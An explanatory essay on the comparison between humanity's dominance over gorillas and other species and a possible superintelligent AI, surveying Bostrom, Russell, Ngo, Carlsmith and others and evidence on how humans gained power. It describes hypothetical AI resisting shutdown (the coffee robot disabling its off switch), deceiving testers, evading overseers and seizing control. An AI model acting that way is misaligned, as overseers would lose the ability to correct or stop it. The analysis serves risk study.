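# The comparison between human dominance over other species and advanced AI

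## The comparison and its origins

The fate of most other large animals now depends on human decisions, even though humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals. Gorillas are the usual example. A gorilla can easily overpower a person, but gorillas survive only where people leave them forest and refrain from shooting them. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a warning that if people build machines more capable than themselves, humans may come to depend on those machines as gorillas now depend on humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the warning its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that humans owe their dominance to their brains, since other animals have better muscles and claws, and so a machine with a better brain than ours could come to control our fate.

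"Superintelligence", the word in Bostrom's title, means an AI system, or a group of systems, much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, engineering, planning and persuasion. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it outperforms humans only at chess. The term describes only a system's abilities, not its goals.

The gorilla comparison illustrates the risk of disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Extinction is the extreme case, but people who lived comfortably only because machines they could not overrule allowed it would also be disempowered. This milder outcome is closer to the situation of gorillas, which are endangered but alive.

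The comparison has two other versions. In one, which Stephen Hawking made famous, engineers building a reservoir flood an anthill that is in the way, though they have nothing against ants. The other uses the Neanderthals, a human population with brains about as large as ours, who vanished roughly 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Writers cite the Neanderthals when they want an example in which the losing side was nearly as capable as the winning side.

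These versions support different worries. The gorilla case concerns who is in control, the anthill case concerns indifference, and the Neanderthal case concerns replacement by a near equal. A machine that cared about people would not treat them like ants, but it could still leave them without control, like the gorillas. Someone who doubts that machines will ever surpass humans by as much as humans surpass gorillas may still have to consider the Neanderthal case, because a small advantage may have been enough for humans to replace them.

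### From Butler to Good

The comparison predates the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a version of it in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. It appeared in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and had developed as far as the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He thought usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, because engineers kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

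Butler compared humans to domestic animals. They would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, he wrote, and would probably live better than in their present "wild state". He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, much as people need their livestock. This would hold only until machines could reproduce without human help, a prospect he thought very remote, although machinery was already helping to make machinery. In the last lines, he called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if readers thought such a war impossible, this only proved that their servitude had begun.

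It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. In the same letter he claimed that eating meat has added far more to animals' happiness than it has taken away, which reads like a joke about kind masters. Two years later, in another letter to the same newspaper, he described machines as extensions of the human body and no longer as a rival species. Still, the 1863 letter contains a complete position, in which humans lose supremacy but survive because the machines depend on them.

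Butler took up the theme again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing, a mathematician and founder of computer science, referred to the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, that they would not die, and that they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, and he offered no way to avoid this. Nothing in his reasoning gives the machines a need for people, which had protected humans in Butler's account.

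I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, gave a reason why the gap might open fast. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often omit when they quote the sentence.

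Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was writing during the Cold War, and the documentary filmmaker James Barrat suggests in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good saw mounting problems, such as the arms race and pollution, as too hard for people to solve unaided.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind. That year he wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, for an award ceremony. Nobody read it aloud, and his former assistant gave it to Barrat after Good's death. In it Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He changed his mind because he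 no longer believed rival countries could restrain themselves, not because of anything about the machine itself. One can therefore accept everything he wrote about the intelligence explosion and still reach either conclusion, depending on how one judges human institutions.

### Sparrows, owls and gorillas

Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable, also published separately as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after their old and young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, sends scouts to find an owlet or an egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies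 off, and the story ends with the two or three birds who stay behind trying to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, afraid that the others will come back before they have an answer.

The sparrows in Bostrom's fable choose to look for an owl, whereas gorillas never decided to have humans around. This difference interested Bostrom, who wrote that humans have an advantage gorillas lacked because they make the first move. His conclusion from the gorilla comparison is therefore conditional, and much of the book deals with the conditions. Once a superintelligence existed, humanity's fate would depend on what it did, and Oxford University Press's description of the book says that even human survival would depend on its goals. People therefore have to settle those goals before they build the machine. Scronkfinkle likewise wanted the sparrows to learn how to tame an owl before they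 brought one home, while Pastus wanted to find the owl first.

The fable favors its conclusion, though, because owls eat sparrows and readers need no argument to see that an untamed owl is dangerous. A machine has no natural prey, so the argument needs another reason to think AI would be dangerous. Bostrom and those who follow him offer a claim about goals.

A system's goals are misaligned when pursuing them leads to outcomes that its developers or the people affected do not want. The system does not have to be hostile for this to happen. King Midas, for example, sincerely wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, but he stated his wish badly and starved.

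The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not notice such mistakes and correct its own aims. Bostrom named the thesis. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the idea to David Hume and illustrates it with a self-driving car. Improving the car's driving will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program may well understand, but that the trouble will not count as a problem for the machine if its goal leaves out what people care about.

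The thesis shows only that a clever machine could have odd or harmful goals. Instrumental convergence is the further claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, even without any fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. If both claims are right, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could come into conflict with people without having any predatory instinct.

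Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gave the gorilla version of the comparison its name. In 2016 he remarked in *Scientific American* that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably be wishing they had not. He called this "the gorilla problem" in his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he defined it as the problem of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. The 2016 remark is biologically imprecise because gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor, and gorillas did not design humans, as Russell concedes with the word "accidentally".

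One objection to the comparison is that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" describes nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them. This reply succeeds against Kelly because it shows that one species can dominate another without beating it at everything. But it does not settle which abilities produce the dominance, and forecasts about machines depend on that.

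In the talk, Russell said that the only response to the "queasy feeling" the gorilla comparison produces, taken alone, would be to stop AI research. He was "not having that", given the benefits of AI and the fact that he works in the field. He also had little faith in the off switch, because he thought a superintelligent machine would already have thought of it. Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but added that even then they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Russell therefore asked what goes wrong, and took his answer from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

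Russell proposes to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from the choices people make. The coffee robot would then reason that a human would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong. Because it wants to avoid doing wrong but does not know exactly what counts as wrong, it has a reason not to disable its off switch. The strength of this incentive depends on how uncertain the robot is.

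That dependence is a concern because a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns. When the TED host asked whether learning might lead the robot to change its goals, Russell said that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. This is reassuring if the learning goes well, but a machine that became confident in a mistaken picture of human preferences would lose its reason to accept correction when people needed to correct it.

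The gorilla comparison therefore plays a smaller part in Russell's argument than the name "gorilla problem" suggests. He uses it to raise the question of control, but his answer concerns the machines' goals. If his design succeeded, people would still control machines far more intelligent than themselves, whereas gorillas have no such control over humans.

### The second species

Since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, writers have increasingly described AI as a new species. *The Economist* ended its review of the book by saying that the arrival of a second intelligent species on Earth deserved hard thinking, and in 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out what he called the second species argument. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compared AI to aliens instead. He wrote that there would be pandemonium if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years,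 yet the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had produced very little reaction. One large difference, he noted, is that people have some say over AI. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) used both comparisons to describe a danger to culture. He argued that an AI that used human language to tell its own stories would be a second highly intelligent species, and that dealing with it would resemble the arrival of extraterrestrials.

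The starkest recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published in September 2025. The book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Developers train AI systems and do not write their goals in by hand, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would end up with aims nobody chose. They argue that it would then use the world's resources for its own ends, and that humans would lose any contest over them. In a parable early in the book, gods compete through the species they have made, and the god of the hominids claims victory while the others see only a soft-bodied ape. The parable illustrates that the losing side may be unable to foresee how it will lose. Yudkowsky and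 Soares conclude that governments should halt the development of superintelligence everywhere by international agreement. This is far from Russell's position and closer to Butler's last paragraph.

The book became a bestseller and divided its reviewers. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, rejected its case outright. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, objected to the authors' near-certainty and to how heavily they based it on an analogy with evolution. AI developers can inspect the minds they produce and test them before release, however imperfectly, while evolution involved no such inspection or testing.

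## The argument in premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AI to a new species when he has only two sentences to explain its danger. He set out the argument in January 2024, in the first essay of the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do about as well as humans at a wide range of tasks. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith likes the argument as a prompt for intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

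The argument has at least two gaps. Its premise includes the words "more powerful than humans", but much of the disagreement is about whether greater ability would bring greater power. The argument also leaves out what the newcomers would want. A more powerful species that wanted the same things as people, or wanted very little, might be unsettling to live beside without being a threat. If there is time for another sentence, Carlsmith adds that people will not be able to stop superintelligent AIs that end up pursuing goals in conflict with human interests. This brings in goals but gives no reason to expect that AIs would have conflicting ones.

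### Ngo's four claims

Richard Ngo had worked on the same gaps more than three years earlier. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, began with the worry that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. He thought this short statement relied on vague concepts, so he replaced it with four claims. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argued, there is a significant chance that:

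1. people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
3. their goals will be misaligned with ours;
4. the development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo expects AIs to become agents because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and because a goal learned on small tasks will sometimes generalise into a larger one. He expects misalignment because human desires are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The AIs would gain control through better intelligence, technology and coordination. He thinks the likelihood of this depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain the systems in use, and how well countries and companies cooperate.

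Ngo is most confident in the claim about intelligence, then in the one about control, then misalignment, and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. He ranks each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In symbols, the ranking is

P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1).

The chance that all four claims hold is the product of these four numbers, so it cannot be larger than the smallest of them. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that very intelligent AIs will be agents with large-scale goals cannot give the whole argument more than a 20% chance, however sure they are that such agents would win a struggle with humans.

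Ngo's doubts about goals come partly from a worry about anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. He concedes that he may have relied on it too much, but finds it unclear how anyone could reason about generally intelligent systems without it, since humans are the best example available. Humans succeeded through both intelligence and what he calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which he thinks they would have got nowhere. This is a problem for the species comparison because nobody has observed human-level intelligence without that drive. Ngo is least sure about whether training gives an AI anything similar.

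He does not think people need to settle these doubts before taking the argument seriously, because AGI may be the biggest event in history even if nobody can say what it will look like. But he warns against claiming that AI safety would still be a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. If the chance were that low, he writes, the concepts behind the argument would probably be confused, and researchers should clarify them first.

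### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into smaller parts and assigned a probability to each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith asked whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

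The table gives his credences (subjective probabilities). Each one assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column gives their running product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
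| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The 65% for feasibility is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He leaves a 20% chance that the premise about incentives is false, because collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work without any strategic planning. He gives the premise about the difficulty of alignment 40%. He expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would avoid seeking power in all circumstances, but developers may only need one that avoids it in the circumstances it actually meets, which could be much easier. He also expects ordinary testing to expose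 many dangerous systems before release, unless the systems deceive their testers, and he is unsure how common successful deception would be.

Carlsmith expects "warning shots", smaller failures in weaker systems, to come first, so the trillion-dollar premise can be true only if people respond badly to them. He doubts they will be enough. A more capable system can better predict which attempts people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer even if the system's objectives had not improved. His 40% for the disempowerment of everyone on Earth reflects how far that outcome exceeds a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

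Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. With low or high values for the premises, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. Multiplying many premises can also bias the result downward, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise lowers the total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he already knew his first answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

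The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks the framing may push estimates too low. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead list what must go right for catastrophe to become extremely unlikely. Carlsmith partly agrees and treats his figure as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. But he also points out that an argument with few premises can hide how much must be true for its conclusion to follow. The arithmetic can't show which list to use, since it works equally well for both.

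In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his overall estimate above 10%. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of the AI model Claude at Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gave no new credences for the premises in either statement, so readers cannot tell which of them he had changed his mind about. The later statement also has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six-premise scenario, so it is a poor guide to how far his original estimate has moved. The chances of extinction in his later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, including 50% and 60%, are hypothetical figures he used to illustrate a race between two countries.

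### What the species comparison contributes

Carlsmith's 2021 report discusses humans and chimpanzees as background, before its six premises. He calls the comparison suggestive but far from airtight, partly because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

The comparison is most relevant to Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment and Ngo's claim about control, because better planning, learning and cooperation did give humans power over other species. It also slightly supports the idea that AI could become much more intelligent than people, since Carlsmith notes that the differences between species suggest the human brain is not the upper limit. But it does not help anyone estimate what an advanced AI system would cost to build or how much money companies could make from it.

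The comparison is least useful for judging what goals an AI will have. Nobody can learn from the fate of gorillas whether a program trained to answer questions will develop large-scale aims of its own, or whether its developers could give it harmless ones. If the comparison were convincing enough to raise Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment from 40% to certainty, his total would rise from 5% to about 13%, with his other numbers unchanged. If the premise about the difficulty of alignment then fell from 40% to 10%, the total would drop to about 3%, and further evidence about humans and other animals would not raise it again.

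Carlsmith uses an animal comparison for another part of the argument, but here the animals stand for AI systems. He imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and devise winning political strategies. They cooperate only because people have arranged their rewards well, and they would seize power if it got them more food and entertainment. He expects that people would use them anyway, because a candidate or company that refused would lose to a rival that did not. The story makes it easier to see why people might release a system they knew to be risky. It does not show that AI systems would have selfish goals, because Carlsmith assumes that the chimpanzees have them.

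The name "second species argument" can obscure how much the argument depends on its claims about goals. Ngo uses the name for all four of his claims together. The research group AI Impacts, in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), uses it for a separate argument that starts from the reasons humans dominate other animals, and puts the claims about agents and their goals under another heading, "competent non-aligned agents". A person can therefore accept the comparison in AI Impacts' sense and still reject Ngo's claims about agency and misalignment.

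One objection on the AI Impacts list is that the argument about competent agents seems to apply to corporations too. They can also be very capable and have their own goals, so the argument's supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Carlsmith's report contains a partial answer. Corporations outdo individuals at some things, but they still depend on human abilities, and human values guide them in important ways. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems would not have those limits. This reply is reasonable, but it again depends on what goals the AI systems have.

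### Loss of control, displacement and extinction

Writers who use the comparison often move between three conclusions without saying so. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Displacement means AI systems take over the work, resources or places that people depend on, leaving people marginal or few. Extinction means no humans remain.

Loss of control and displacement can each happen without the other, and neither requires anyone to die. The domesticated humans in Butler's letter have lost control but have not been displaced, because the machines need them and look after them. Machines could also displace people from nearly all work while people kept the legal authority and the practical means to switch the machines off.

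Loss of control also comes in degrees. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or take over infrastructure, and that people will contain them and then recall products or pass new laws. Disempowerment is a lasting and general loss of control, and it does not require a single ruling machine. Carlsmith points out that humans as a group have power over chimpanzees even though no one person or institution rules the world. Ngo likewise does not expect having many AIs to make people much safer. In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Daniel Filan asked him about groups of AIs, and he answered that copying a trained model takes very few resources and that copies of a misaligned model will also be misaligned.

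Evidence for one of these conclusions does not establish the next. An experiment in which an AI system evades its overseers is evidence about loss of control, but to infer displacement, one would also need to know whether such systems would run most of science and industry. Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" only if the most capable systems both seek power in unintended ways and drive most of the world's economic and technological growth.

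For the argument to reach extinction, AI systems need a reason to kill people or to ruin the conditions people need to live. Carlsmith writes that harming humans could be useful to an AI system if they threatened its plans or competed with it for power and resources. That threat would be greatest while the struggle for control was undecided. Once AI systems were securely in control, people might no longer be worth attacking, and their survival would depend on what the systems did with land, energy and air. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Developers might also train a system never to harm people directly but fail to stop it from seeking power.

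If someone puts the chance of disempowerment at 10%, the chance of extinction by that route could be anywhere from almost zero to 10%, depending on how likely disempowerment is to end in everyone's death.

Some statements of the argument blur this difference. AI Impacts' earlier list, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, counts driving other species extinct as part of how humans control the world. In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith describes scenarios in which humanity is "killed or disempowered". Grouping the two makes sense there because he is arguing that people should be able to slow AI development, and either outcome would be reason enough to do so.

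In the 2021 report, Carlsmith treated disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself. He gave that premise a 95% probability because he doubted that AI systems would create a good future after taking power against people's wishes. He allowed that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right if people chose it knowingly. His overall estimate of 5% therefore includes futures in which people survive, and he gave no separate estimate for human extinction.

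## How humans gained power over other species

The prediction that more capable machines would gain control over people rests on the premise that greater intelligence gave humans control over other species. The cause of that control is disputed. If it came mostly from something other than intelligence, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still lack what made humans dominant.

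### The extent of human dominance

Biologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of their members. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon, livestock about 0.1, and all wild mammals together about 0.007. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) uses a newer survey of wild mammals and puts humans at 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, at 5%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

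As humans displaced wild mammals, they also increased the total mass of mammals. About 100,000 years ago land mammals weighed roughly 120 million tonnes, nearly all of it wild. Wild mammal biomass has since fallen by about 85%, yet mammals as a whole now weigh some 1,100 million tonnes, because people cleared land, made fertiliser and burned fossil fuels to feed themselves and their herds. The prehistoric figures are uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that media and campaigners have largely ignored this. The present shares are more reliable, and Our World in Data expects better counts to change the wild share by a few percentage points at most.

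Biomass is a poor measure of power. Termites weigh about as much as humans in total, and cattle, at 38% of mammal biomass, weigh slightly more, but people decide how many cattle there will be. People increasingly decide this for wild animals too. Europe's wolf population has grown more than eighteenfold since the 1960s, and *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) connects such recoveries with people's greater tolerance of large animals.

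Svenning and colleagues report that of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, 11 survive. The rest, including giant ground sloths and several kinds of elephant, disappeared over roughly the last 50,000 years, many of them before anyone farmed. Researchers have argued for two centuries about the cause, mainly over whether it was humans or climate. Svenning and colleagues blame humans, partly because very few small animals and plants went extinct, and partly because the losses came at widely different times in different regions.

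The geographic pattern of large-animal extinctions also suggests that humans were responsible. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, heavier in the Americas and almost total in Australia. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* relates this pattern to how long the animals had lived alongside humans and extinct human relatives. Extinction was uniformly high where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and was linked to climate only in Eurasia.

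This kind of dominance can take a very long time to show. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, an analysis of 659 fossil ages, dates the disappearance of the continent's large animals to about 13,500 years after people arrived. Hunters with stone tools could have wiped out a species over that period without any generation noticing.

The online forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* applies this record to AI. It notes that more large animals survived in Africa, where they evolved alongside humans, and suggests that people might likewise adapt as AI develops. But African animals had a very long time to adapt to hunters who improved slowly, while AI companies release new models every few months.

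Estimates of extinction today vary with what researchers count. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, warned that up to one million species face extinction, many within decades. It put the current extinction rate at tens to hundreds of times the average of the past ten million years, according to Scientific American's *Humans Are Driving One Million Species to Extinction*. The Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of species at risk, classed 47,187 of 169,420 assessed species as threatened, or about 28%. The share is lower for birds, at 11.5%, but 61% of bird species have shrinking populations, as NDTV reported from a later update.

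Far fewer groups have already died out. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had gone extinct since 1500, or 0.45% of those assessed. About three quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands, and extinctions peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s. Wiens and Saban therefore reject an earlier claim, based on land vertebrates alone, that the loss of genera is accelerating into a mass extinction. Their result is compatible with the IPBES warning, because a species can be close to extinction without yet adding to the count of lost genera.

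Most species have so far survived human dominance, so the record does not show that a weaker species usually dies out. The danger has been greatest for large animals and those confined to islands.

### Intelligence, culture and cooperation

One explanation of human power is that each human brain is a better general problem-solver than any other animal's. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, following a person's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

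On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape only about a third. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have a special talent for learning from others, which gives them access to what their group knows.

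The experiment compared apes with very young children, so its results do not extend to adults, who plainly reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees do. How much of that advantage adults owe to teaching and language is an open question. The social tasks may also have been unfair to the apes. The psychologist David Leavens and others have objected that in such comparisons the children deal with their own species, while the apes deal with another. The result is still some evidence against the idea that humans begin life with a large lead in every kind of thinking.

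The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations because people learn from one another. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate it without knowing the full method, grew weaker, and died. John King, the only survivor of the final party, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a preparation method that one person would be unlikely to work out while starving.

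Henrich had earlier written down a simple model of how such knowledge grows or decays, in a 2004 paper on Tasmania. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Copying loses something, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. But learners also vary, by an amount β, and occasionally one of them does better than the person they copied. With a particular bell-like curve for this variation, the average skill changes in each generation by

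Δz = β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

Skill grows when the first term is larger than the second, which happens once the population exceeds

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If the usual loss is eight times the variation, a population needs about 1,670 learners to make progress. If better teaching halves the loss, about 31 are enough. One group can therefore build up technology while another, equally clever group loses it.

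Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) disputed this explanation. They argued that the archaeological record gives little support to a link between population size and tool complexity, and they questioned the model's assumption that everyone copies the best person. The model is still useful for showing how a small change in copying could have a very large effect, even if nobody can say where the threshold lay for real societies.

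Other writers emphasise cooperation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Sapiens* that humans dominate because large numbers of strangers can cooperate flexibly, united by shared beliefs in things such as money, laws and gods. Chimpanzees cooperate too, but mostly with animals they know. A lone hunter would have struggled to kill a mammoth, and no one could build a port or run a vaccination campaign alone.

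Culture and cooperation are hard to separate, since large groups preserve more knowledge and better techniques can feed larger groups. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) describes human history as a joint growth in energy use, information processing and social networks. Its energy figures show that little of this growth came from changes in the human body. The bodies of hunter-gatherers and of people in industrial countries use about as much energy as expected for mammals of their size. With fuel and electricity included, average consumption across countries is about 3,600 watts per person. It was about 9,500 watts in the United States in 2014 and about 26,000 watts in Qatar, the highest in the data and some 325 times what a resting body needs.

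Differences in individual brains cannot explain the large differences between human societies. But culture is not enough without intelligence, since chimpanzees raised among people, with human tools and teachers, do not learn engineering. Most likely, humans needed unusual brains, particularly for learning from others, and those brains gave them power over other species only after many generations of shared learning.

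### Chimpanzees and mice

Carlsmith's counterexample of chimpanzees and mice fits this account. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees, which are smarter than mice, should have some control over them, but they have almost none. They do not determine where mice live or how many there are. Chimpanzees use their intelligence to find food and deal with one another, with little effect on mice.

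One possible explanation is that an animal needs a certain level of intelligence before it can reshape the lives of others, and that below this threshold extra intelligence only improves its own life. Another is that intelligence gives power over other species only when combined with accumulated knowledge and tools. Both could be true, since the threshold may be the point at which knowledge starts to accumulate. Carlsmith notes that a human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

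Human history is evidence for the importance of accumulated knowledge. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but 70,000 years ago there were perhaps only a few hundred thousand people (Klotz, 2026, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*). So for most of its history, the species had human brains but came nowhere near controlling the planet.

Nobody can therefore predict how much power an AI system will have solely from how far it outperforms people on tests. A system might be well ahead of humans and still not dominate them, just as chimpanzees are smarter than mice but do not dominate them. Or a small improvement might take it past a threshold that nobody had recognised. Humans are the only species known to have crossed such a threshold, and they did so slowly, leaving no record of which ability made the difference.

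Chimpanzees would have had to create science and industry from nothing, but an AI system does not have to. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and people then connect it to existing computers, laboratories and markets. If chimpanzees lacked power because they had no accumulated culture, their case offers little reassurance about AI systems, which start with much of ours.

Klotz also questions the value of intelligence. He measures success by how long a line of organisms lasts, and by that standard humans have achieved very little. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, and mass extinctions have not spared the cleverer species. Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. He infers that even an AI with good goals would inherit this danger.

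Klotz may be right that intelligence is a poor way to last, but a species can last a long time without gaining control over others. Horseshoe crabs survived for hundreds of millions of years, and people now collect them for bait and for their blood. Someone worried about AI could accept everything Klotz writes about evolution and still expect a short-lived, intelligent newcomer to do great damage to others.

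### Which sources of power AI has

Computers have advantages over brains in speed and size. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while ordinary processors run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals travel about a million times faster in optical cables than in nerves. Carlsmith, who takes these figures from Bostrom, adds that computers can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These speeds are for individual components. A present-day AI model can read and write far faster than a person, but it does not think ten million times faster, because it needs an enormous number of processor operations to produce one word.

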